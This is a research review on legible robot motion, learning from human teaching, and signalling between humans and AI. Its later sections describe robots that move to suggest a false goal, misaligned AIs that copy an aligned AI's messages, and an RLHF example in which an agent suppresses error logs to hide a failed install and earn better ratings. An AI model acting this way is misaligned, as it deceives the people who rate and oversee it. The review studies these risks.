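Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

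The weight f(t) is largest at the start, half as large at the midpoint and zero at the end, so a motion whose goal becomes clear only on arrival gets a low score.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two objects stand near each other, the direct path to either costs 10, and the observer initially has no idea which one is the robot's goal. The table gives the probability she assigns to the true goal about halfway along three possible paths.

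| Path | Cost so far | Cheapest way on to the true goal | Cheapest way on to the other goal | Probability of the true goal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 55% | 10 |
| Bowed away from the other object | 5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 82% | 10.5 |
| Wide detour | 8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 88% | 16 |

On the direct path, the observer can do little better than guess, because the robot would have moved in almost the same way to reach the other object. The bowed path has a cost 0.5 higher and leaves her fairly sure of the goal. It is also less predictable: its score is exp(−10.5), about 61% of the direct path's. If there were only one object, the direct path would be both predictable and legible. The two properties conflict when the efficient path to one goal runs close to the efficient path to another, as often happens on a crowded table. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed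 that this conflict can occur.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The wide detour has the highest probability in the table, although its cost is 60% higher than the direct path's. The legibility measure does not penalise this. The cost so far is the same for either goal, so it cancels out of the observer's calculation, and only the difference between the two remaining costs matters. The modelled observer must also divide all her belief between the two goals, however strange the motion becomes, whereas a real person may decide that the robot has some other goal or has broken down.

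Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) ran into this problem in *Generating Legible Motion*, when a computer search for the most legible motion produced some results that were too unpredictable. They therefore confined the search to a "trust region" of motions that are still predictable enough for the observer model to be credible. Because predictability depends only on cost, the region is set by a ceiling on cost. A ceiling of 11 in the example would allow the bowed path and rule out the detour. In tests with novice users, optimising for legibility made the robot's goal easier to read within the region, but motion outside it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

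The same problem arises when a robot chooses a sequence of actions instead of a path through space. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, took standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, and generated up to 200 plans for each. They picked the plan with the best legibility score after a penalty for length. The observer was a program that had to tell the true goal from three others. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones, for an observer who sees every action.

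| Type of problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32× | 1.10× | 1.26× | 1.10× |
| Logistics | 3.08× | 3.21× | 1.43× | 1.17× |
| Blocks | 2.44× | 6.24× | 1.24× | 2.54× |
| Grid | 1.03× | 1.35× | 1.00× | 1.22× |

Without a penalty for length, the chosen plans in the blocks problems were more than six times as long as necessary, partly because the planner could raise its score by repeating loops of actions. A penalty of 0.01 per unit of length removed most of the extra length in the logistics problems and kept some of the gain in legibility. With a penalty ten times larger, the planner chose the shortest plan or one close to it, and the gain almost disappeared. The extra length that legibility required varied so much between types of problem that Persiani and Hellström doubt anyone can predict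 it.

They also point out that a plan has to be legible given the observer's understanding of the task, which may differ from the robot's. In their example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map that shows none of the obstacles. The route that would best show her which room the robot is heading for goes over some of those obstacles. To find this route, the robot needs a model of how she models the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise say that a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer expects. If the robot has the wrong one, it may take a detour that doesn't make its goal any clearer to her.

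### When a clearer leader helps the team

The extra time or effort a legible action takes is worthwhile only if teammates use what they learn from it. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance on a physical task that people and a robot did together, and increased people's trust and comfort. The thesis also applies the same mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which motion reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests the wrong goal.

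In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of legible behaviour in teams of two software agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to deal with its targets, and a follower had to infer the next target from the leader's moves. In one condition, the leader acted efficiently. In the other, it earned reward for actions that were more probable under its true objective than under the alternatives. The follower was the same in both conditions.

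In the first task, two agents had to work together to collect each of six pieces of food from a grid. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in fewer steps on five of the seven sizes and were about equal on the other two (38 steps against 39, and 54 against 55). On the larger grids, the follower identified the next target roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner. On the smallest grid, it did so at most one step sooner. Faria and colleagues count that difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.08 is above their threshold of 0.05.

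In the second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10 × 10 grid, the legible team needed about 90 steps and the efficient team about 113. On a 15 × 15 grid, the legible leader's follower still recognised the next target sooner, but both teams took about 135 steps. On a 20 × 20 grid, legibility affected neither the number of steps nor how soon the follower recognised the target. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader on a large grid gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the follower's slower understanding. Food stays where it is while the leader takes the clearer route, so a detour delays the team less when collecting food than when chasing prey. The researchers propose that a leader should switch between legible and efficient movement as the situation changes.

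These followers were programs that drew inferences by a fixed rule. The results show what a team can gain from a legible leader when the follower reasons roughly as the leader expects, but not how often a human follower would reason that way.

### Showing a belief instead of a goal

In most of this work, the robot has its own goal, which the observer does not know. An assistant's user instead needs to find out whether the assistant has understood her goal.

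*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) applies legible motion to shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what she is reaching for and helps. The work is aimed at people with motor impairments, who find steering tiring. Suppose she wants a tissue that is next to a cup. An efficient robot moves straight towards the tissue, but the cup is in roughly the same direction, so she can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right object and has to keep steering.

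The method takes the robot's most probable goal, θ*, and scores each possible robot action by how well it distinguishes that goal from the closest rival:

L(a) = log P(a | θ*) − log max P(a | θ), where the maximum runs over all other goals θ

P(a | θ) is the probability that a person who wanted θ would take action a, according to the noisy-rationality model the robot also uses to interpret her joystick movements. If an action is three times as likely for someone who wants the tissue as for someone who wants the cup, its legibility score L is log 3, or about 1.1. If it is equally likely for both people, L is 0. The robot chooses the action with the highest value of λL + Q, where Q measures how close the action brings the arm to θ* and λ sets the weight on legibility. The method assumes that she will interpret the robot's movements in the way the robot interprets hers.

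Control also shifts with the robot's confidence. The user's commands normally have a weight of 60% in the combined movement. Once the robot's belief in θ* exceeds 0.6, the weight of her commands falls as the belief strengthens and the arm gets closer, down to a minimum of 20%. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a screen, where 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each of 300 trials, the researchers paused the task to ask participants whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

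| | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the target the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

People correctly identified the standard robot's inferred target about half the time, roughly what guessing would produce. Medium legibility had nearly all the benefits of high legibility, which some participants found too assertive.

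In a second study, 15 people steered a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, they used the joystick 27% less and rated the robot's behaviour much more intuitive (8.3 against 5.1). The task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds against 9.9), but the assistance is probably worth the extra time for someone who finds steering difficult.

The studies give better evidence about delegating than about correcting. The first question counted "yes" answers, whether or not they were right. The second has a related weakness, because a participant who merely assumed the robot had understood her would name her own target, and be correct whenever it had. Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a legible robot could then make its mistake more obvious but also harder to resist, since its share of control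 grows with its confidence. The case for legibility depends partly on people catching errors early, so this is the most important test still to run.

A robot could also say what it is doing. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a robot's camera image and planned movement into spoken sentences about what it intends and what the user should do. Sixteen people tried it during feeding and simulated bathing and shaving. They rated their understanding of the robot higher than when it was silent or used a stock phrase such as "I'm moving towards your [body part]". Speech can explain the robot's intention without a detour, and it can convey things that are hard to show in a movement, such as a request to take a bite. But the system works only with movements planned in advance, partly because its language models are slow. Liu and colleagues object to separate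 feedback channels in general because the user must divide her attention between the feedback and the steering. Wang and colleagues' study did not test this objection, because its participants were not steering anything.

### Explanations that let the person repair what the robot learned

A robot can bend its path to show which of two boxes it has in mind, but this is a poor way to show a reward function that weighs several considerations against each other. A person who wants to correct such a function needs to know which part is wrong. In Sanneman and Shah's proposal of transparent value alignment, the robot repeatedly explains what it has learned about a person's objective, and the person responds with corrections. Yuan and co-authors (2022) built a similar two-way exchange into a game where a human commander directs a team of robot scouts. The scouts do not know how the commander ranks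 several competing aims. They propose actions, explain them, and use her feedback to revise their estimate of her priorities.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address a specific gap in what demonstrations can teach. A person guides a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Either she does not care about the laptop, or she does care and was concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues express the ambiguity by giving each feature i of the task its own reliability β_i:

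P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ))

Here τ is a demonstration, φ_i(τ) measures feature i over the demonstration, and θ_i is how much she cares about that feature. If she paid no attention to the laptop, its β_i is zero and her demonstrations are equally probable whatever the value of θ_i, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not show how much she cares about it.

Their method looks for features that vary more than they should. It simulates demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and records how much each feature varies when attended to and when ignored. It then finds the set of neglected features that best accounts for the real demonstrations. The robot tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high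 β to the features it named and a low β to the rest, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulation, these requests generally led to a better reward function than requests about randomly chosen features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first performed the task as it had learned it, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers had told everyone all four aims of the task beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether a correct explanation helps, not whether the robot could identify the feature itself. With the explanation, the learned reward function improved by 2.1% of the full range of possible scores. It got worse by 1.8% when the robot gave no guidance and by 1.6% when it performed the task first. The explanation did not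 reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

Participants who watched the robot perform the task often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. This shows that watching a robot carry out a mistaken objective may not be enough to find the mistake. It is not evidence against legible motion, because the robot had not chosen its movement to be legible. Some participants still liked having a concrete path to correct, and one described making the smallest change that would fix the problem.

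Most of the measured benefit came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues dropped the special weights and treated every demonstration alike, the reward function learned after an explanation also got slightly worse, by 0.017. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The researchers argue that only the explanation justifies the weights, because only then can the robot reasonably assume what the person was attending to. Nearly all participants said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, which supports this argument. By telling participants what it did not know, the robot gained a more accurate model of how they chose their next demonstrations.

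## The case for reading people literally

The robot that asked about the laptop had a good idea of what people's next demonstrations were meant to teach, but most robots have to guess whether a person is teaching them at all. Milli and Dragan ask which wrong guess does less harm, and they argue for assuming that the person is not teaching.

Milli and Dragan accept that a pragmatic robot does best with someone whose teaching matches its model of them, but they worry that the designer usually can't know whether a given user will teach. If the robot needs an exact account of how people teach, the designer has to write down a model of the human instead of an objective, and Milli and Dragan think this may be at least as hard.

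### A ranking in three steps

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human with strategy H and a robot with strategy R earn together. The payoff can be the reward they collect, as in the assistance game, or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the objective. The argument asks more of the robot than of the human:

- The robot makes a best response, BR(H), when no other robot strategy would earn more with that human: U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every R.
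- The human makes an improving response, IR(R), when she earns at least as much with that robot as her previous strategy H did: U(IR(R), R) ≥ U(H, R).

An improving response allows the human to be irrational in almost any way, as long as her attempt to teach does not make matters worse. A best response would require her to find the most informative demonstration every time, which Milli and Dragan consider unrealistic.

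Start with a literal human, H_lit. The literal robot, R_lit, is the best response to her. The pedagogic human, H_ped, is an improving response to R_lit, and the pragmatic robot, R_prag, is the best response to H_ped. In any game with a shared payoff:

U(H_ped, R_prag) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_prag)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R_prag is a best response to H_ped, so it earns at least as much with her as R_lit does.
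2. H_ped is an improving response to R_lit, so she earns at least as much with it as H_lit does.
3. R_lit is a best response to H_lit, so it earns at least as much with her as R_prag does.

The robot has the wrong model of the human when a literal robot is paired with a pedagogic human and when a pragmatic robot is paired with a literal human. The first pairing ranks higher because the pedagogic human chose her actions to suit a literal robot, which is what she is paired with. In the second, the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching, but she did not choose them to suit any robot. The literal robot also has the better worst case, since its reward is lowest with a literal human, and a pragmatic robot earns no more than that with her.

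Each inequality in the ranking allows a tie, so Milli and Dragan claim slightly more than they prove when they write that a pragmatic robot with a literal human "always" does worse. The ranking also gives only an order, and a designer needs to know how large the gaps are and how many people are literal. With the payoffs in the earlier lawn example, a pragmatic robot averages half a point more than a literal one if the human teaches and a quarter of a point less if she does not, so it does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

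### What people do when they are asked to show

Milli and Dragan tested their argument on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved a marker around a small grid of coloured tiles. The yellow goal tile was worth 10 points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised as a learner. For each reward function, they found out by trial and error which colours were dangerous, then used what they had learned on a new grid.

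The researchers then split the participants into two groups and told all of them which colours were safe. The "doing" group earned points worth two cents each. The "showing" group earned points in the same way, but they were also told that another person would watch their path and use the information on a different grid. Their bonus would include whatever that person earned.

People in the doing group took efficient routes to the goal. Those in the showing group walked across several kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. The two groups did not differ detectably in points won, so teaching reduced the showing group's points little, if at all.

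Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which estimated the reward function better from the showing group's paths. This supports the second step of the ranking, since a literal learner benefited when people tried to teach.

Another experiment in the same paper hints at a problem for the pragmatic robot. A separate group of sixty people had to reach one of three possible goals, and half of them also had to show a partner which goal held the reward. As the researchers' model of teaching predicted, this half favoured routes that ruled out the other goals. For one goal, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing, but the showing half took a swerving route to it about three times as often as the other half. A robot that relied on the model would not have expected this swerve, which Ho and colleagues suggest was meant to stress where people were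 heading.

### Two robots and real teachers

In the reanalysis, Milli and Dragan calculated how often each robot would pick the right reward function out of eight, given the paths people had taken. Both robots started with all eight equally likely and guessed the one that ended up most probable.

The models of the human came from a follow-up paper, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018). The literal human in these models is noisily rational. So is the pedagogic human, but she pursues a modified reward that pays her for improving the learner's belief:

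r′ = r + κ · (b′(θ) − b(θ))

Here r is the ordinary reward for a step, b(θ) and b′(θ) are the literal robot's belief in the true objective before and after the step, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. The settings in the 2018 paper were chosen to make simulated paths look like the human ones.

With simulated teachers, who follow this formula exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as the ranking says it should. With real people, the order from best to worst was:

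1. Literal robot, people who were showing
2. Pragmatic robot, people who were showing
3. Literal robot, people who were doing
4. Pragmatic robot, people who were doing

The literal robot performed better in both groups, so on these results a designer would choose it without knowing whether a user is teaching. However, its lead with people who were showing was not statistically significant. Expecting teaching had no visible benefit in that group, but the data do not establish that it did harm. The ranking also predicts a difference between the two mismatched pairings, and that difference was significant.

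The people asked to teach may not always have done so. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. When the researchers simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

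They also tried a model in which a person follows the pedagogic model with probability α on each move and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the showing group as a whole, but the estimates for individuals tended to fall into two clusters. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time when each had the value estimated for a real participant. Variation between people therefore lowered the robot's accuracy more than a mixture of teaching and doing that was the same for everyone.

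Mixing explains only part of the result. The pragmatic robot loses about ten percentage points because of it, but Milli and Dragan acknowledge that the robot should still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that the analysis did not identify. Milli and Dragan prefer a literal robot mainly because it coped better with these unknown departures.

The participants never saw a robot respond to their paths, so they could not adjust their teaching to it. The 2018 paper also contains evidence against reading people literally. Ho and colleagues showed 464 of the paths to new participants, who had to decide which colours were safe. Half of these observers were told that the person moving the marker knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. Being told this raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14, while seeing a path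 from the showing group raised them by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of expecting teaching depended on whether the path really came from a teacher.

Expecting teaching did not mislead the observers who watched a path from the doing group, so the expectation does not seem harmful in itself when nobody is teaching. The instruction may have made people pay closer attention, or human observers may draw milder conclusions from teaching than the pragmatic robot did. The robot's difficulties could therefore come from its particular model of teaching, and a different model might avoid them.

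### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses about the reward function. They used the mixture model, which predicted the showing group's moves far better than either pure model.

Prediction and inference depend on different parts of a model. To predict what someone with a known objective will do, the model must be right about how likely each action is under that objective. To infer her objective from an action, the model must be right about how much likelier that action is under one objective than under another. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with two objectives, three actions and nine observations:

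| Objective | Action | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₁ | x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ₂ | x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂ | x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's predictive score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine observed actions. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so model 1 is the better predictor.

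The inferential score is the product of the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the true objective, starting from even odds. In both models, x₁ occurs only under θ₁ and x₃ only under θ₂, so only the three observations of x₂ leave any doubt. Model 1 treats x₂ as equally likely under both objectives and gives the true one a probability of 1/2 each time, for a score of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 treats x₂ as twice as likely under θ₂. It gives the true objective a probability of 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, for a score of (1/3) × (2/3)², or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore predicts worse but infers better. (The paper prints this last score as (1/3) × (2/3)³, about 0.099, which would reverse the conclusion. The exponent appears to be a misprint, since only two observations pair θ₂ with x₂.)

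The example proves that the two scores can disagree, but it relies on a mistaken prior. Model 1's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. It loses because the calculation starts from even odds, although θ₂ accounts for six of the nine observations, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct starting odds of two to one for θ₂, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. In the gridworld, each person faced every reward function once, so even odds were correct and a mistaken prior can't explain what went wrong for the pragmatic robot.

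The scores can also disagree when the prior is correct. Suppose a woman always keeps to the left, and crosses the grass on 80% of her walks when this is allowed and 20% when the grass is off limits. Model A includes her habit of keeping left, but in it she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement in either case. Model B has the right figures for the grass, but in it she is equally likely to keep left or right. Model A assigns every walk she takes a probability of 0.5, while model B assigns it 0.4 or 0.1. Model A therefore predicts every walk better, but a robot that used it would learn nothing about whether the grass is off limits. A more predictive model of teachers could likewise be more accurate because it captures details of how people move that have little to do with what they want.

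A designer could fit the model directly for inference, but Milli and Dragan warn that this is much harder to compute, because each action's score then depends on the probability of that action under every possible objective.

### Average payoff and control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. Their block game lets us compare this benefit with the loss in average payoff. Goal A needs both blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the human wanting A, and neither player makes errors. As before, a literal human who wants B picks either place at random. The figures below are calculated from the paper's payoffs, but the paper does not report them.

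| Pairing | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's order, with a tie in the middle. The pragmatic robot does better than the literal one on average only if more than half of people teach.

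The payoffs for goal A support Lazarski and Fisac. A human who wants A can't get it with a literal robot, because the inference ceiling described earlier leads the robot to complete B wherever she puts her block. With a pragmatic robot she always gets A, even if she isn't trying to teach, since the side is the only good place for her block. Only literal humans who want B lose out with a pragmatic robot, since half of them end up with A.

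In this game, the pragmatic robot puts its block at the side after either of the human's moves, so her own block decides the shape. Lazarski and Fisac describe this robot as more responsive to what the human does, but only the literal robot changes its move in response to hers, and its move always completes B. A machine that put every block at the side without inferring anything would give her just as much control. The game shows that a literal robot can take control away from her, but it is weak evidence that pragmatic reasoning is needed to give it back.

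The averages also assume the robot's starting belief is right. If half of people wanted A, instead of the fifth the robot expects, the literal robot would average 1 point, while the pragmatic robot would average 1.5 even if nobody taught. Milli and Dragan's ranking does not cover this kind of error, because a robot's best response is best only for the mix of objectives it expects.

How much this protection lowers the average result depends on the robot's starting belief. If the robot correctly gives A a probability of 0.01, 98% of people must teach for the pragmatic robot to do as well as the literal one. If the probability is above one third, the two robots make the same moves. The average is a reasonable guide for a designer when the unlikely goal is a different arrangement of blocks. But when it is a request to stop pouring boiling water, it is worth accepting a lower average to make sure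 that the person can get the robot to stop.

### Estimating whether a person is teaching

The robot doesn't have to commit itself to one assumption in advance. In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) give the robot a joint belief about the objective θ and the person's teaching strategy φ, which it updates after each action:

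b′(θ, φ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

Suppose, in the lawn example, that the robot initially considers the human equally likely to be literal or pedagogic. When she takes the pavement, its belief that the grass is fine falls from 1/2 to 1/5. This is between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pragmatic robot's 0, and because it is above zero, her later walks can still correct it. (These figures apply the formula to the earlier example.)

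Losey and O'Malley tested the idea with simulated users teaching a robot to sort screws by length. Each user pointed to one screw that counted as short, and the robot sorted the others. Some users tended to choose the short screws closest to the boundary, which indicated where the boundary was. Others chose a short screw more or less at random. Averaged over 100,000 users, a robot that estimated each person's strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed the same strategy for everyone. In another simulation, 90% of users chose screws near the boundary, but the robot initially assumed the two strategies were equally common. Over repeated interactions, its performance still approached that of a robot that was given each user's strategy.

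This advantage takes time to appear, because at the first interaction the robot has not yet observed the person's behavior and does no better than a robot with a fixed mixture of the two strategies. Each simulated user also kept to one of two strategies that the robot already modeled, whereas the people in the gridworld departed from both of Milli and Dragan's models. Milli and Dragan's test assumes the same α for everyone, so although they write that estimating how pedagogic each person is "makes no difference", their result does not rule out a benefit from learning about one person over many rounds.

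Psychologists have proposed similar models of human observers. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe an observer who simultaneously infers what someone wants and whether she means to communicate, though they concentrate on simpler cases. Ho and Griffiths suggest that engineers could start from models that infer whether a partner is trying to be informative.

Milli and Dragan would prefer to help the human teach. They suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach, and according to the second step of the ranking, a literal robot can gain from her teaching without recognising it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried one way of helping in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. Their robot can indicate at any point which next action it estimates is correct, which gives the person an idea of what it has learned about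 her preferences. In two user studies, one with a virtual character and one with a robot that signalled with its gaze, they found that this feedback can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to watch people work with these robots on a real task, without telling them to teach. Malik and colleagues' small pilot can't settle it, because the researchers told people which robot expected teaching. A larger study could compare a literal robot, a pragmatic robot and one that estimates each person's strategy, over enough rounds for people to adapt. It should give some participants objectives to which the robots assign low probability, and report those participants' success separately from the average. Milli and Dragan's case would be stronger if few people taught and those with unlikely objectives still found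 ways to correct the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac's would be stronger if people soon learned which actions the pragmatic robot associates with each objective, because literal humans who want B would then stop getting A by accident.

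## The case against assuming a shared objective

Milli and Dragan disagree with Lazarski and Fisac about how a robot should read people, but both sides assume the robot is trying to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this assumption by contrasting AI with the employees that economists study. An employee has desires of her own, whereas designers could program the right reward function into an AI if they knew how to write it. In their view, misalignment in AI therefore comes entirely from what the human knows and the AI does not.

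A sceptic can accept that the person and the AI share an objective in the game but doubt that this holds for real AI systems. A designer's mistake can leave an AI with a different objective from the one she intended. Even when the objective is the same, the person and the AI may misread each other because each sees only part of the situation. The AI may also have ruled out what the person wants before she starts to teach it.

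### How much a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied what happens when the better-informed party wants something slightly different from what the other party wants. A sender observes a number ω and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action a that affects them both. In the standard example, ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants a to match ω and loses (a − ω)². The sender wants a to exceed ω by a fixed bias b and loses (a − ω − b)². The message itself does not change either party's loss, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. Economists call this cheap talk.

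Suppose an AI knows what share of a company's budget should go to computing, and it wants a share 0.1 higher than the company does. If the company took its reports at face value, the AI would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. A company that expected this would subtract 0.1, which would give the AI a reason to add more. Therefore, only reports vaguer than an exact figure can be credible.

Suppose the AI reports only whether ω is below or above a boundary t. The company then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For the AI to have no reason to lie on either side of the boundary, it must be indifferent between the two reports when ω is exactly t. Its preferred action there, t + b, must lie halfway between the company's two choices:

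t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the company chooses 0.15 or 0.65. If ω is 0.28, the AI prefers 0.38, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below". A three-way report is impossible at this bias, because each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, and ranges of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8 add up to more than 1.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) lists the most informative reports for several biases. The rows for 0.1 and 0.25 follow from the formula.

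| Bias b | Distinct reports possible | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | The sender can report ω exactly |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None, so the receiver learns nothing |

Even a bias of one hundredth of the scale limits the sender to seven possible reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* applies the model to language models because they usually give advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind themselves to a reporting rule that outsiders can verify.

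The ceiling applies only to messages that nobody can check and that don't directly affect payoffs. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that more information can get through when lying lowers the sender's payoff. The ceiling also applies only when players have settled on best responses to each other. According to *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), cheap talk involving reinforcement learners can yield higher payoffs than the best equilibrium, even when preferences differ.

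A user might also consult several AIs with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. One condition is that her payoff is approximately a weighted combination of the AIs' payoffs. In the budget example, two AIs, one biased 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, would meet this condition because the average of their payoffs differs from the company's only by a constant. If every available AI erred in the same direction, the result would not apply.

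### Signals that a misaligned AI can copy

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply signalling theory to the assistance game. The human is the sender, and her message is a set of choices between options. The robot, the receiver, uses these choices to estimate her utility. They conclude that an honest message is always best for her because the robot maximises her payoff.

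"Always" seems too strong when the human's message cannot convey everything she knows. In the paperclip game, a human who slightly preferred staples did better by making one paperclip and one staple, which suggested to the robot that she was indifferent. But the robot shared the gain, so it had no reason to distrust her in this example.

An AI that sends the signals is harder to trust because the human does not know whether it shares her payoff. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who receives messages from an AI that may be misaligned. A misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so the designer cannot identify it by message frequency. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also treats exchanges between people and AI as signalling games. It ranks unchecked conversation as the least trustworthy kind of exchange, below disclosures the person can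 verify.

Legible motion has the same weakness, because a robot can also use its observer model to suggest a false goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied this in their work on deceptive motion. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the observer model from legibility research in a planner that produces both legible and illegible motion.

The earlier example with two objects shows how little evidence the observer has. When a robot curved its path away from one object, she was 82% sure by the halfway point that its goal was the other. A robot whose real goal was the first object could follow the same path to that point and then turn, which would raise its total path cost from 10 to 12. She would see no difference until the turn.

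Suppose a person watching a robot choose between two objects believes that one robot in five is deceptive, and that a deceptive robot starts toward the object it doesn't want, moving exactly as an honest robot would if it wanted that object. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, no opening movement, however exaggerated, can make her more than 80% sure of the robot's goal. (This is an illustration, not a result from the deception research.) Starting toward the wrong object adds distance, which gives the robot a reason not to deceive her. The robot also reveals its goal when it picks something up, but by then it may be too late to intervene.

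### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Misleading behaviour can also arise when nobody intends it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine training on human ratings (RLHF) when the AI sees the whole situation and the human evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator rates each run by what she believes happened. Training treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it rewards runs that look good to her.

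In their main example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. The evaluator reads only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point.

Suppose CUDA installs half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore values the run at −2. If she can see the failure, the total is −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 points but lowers the true total by 1.

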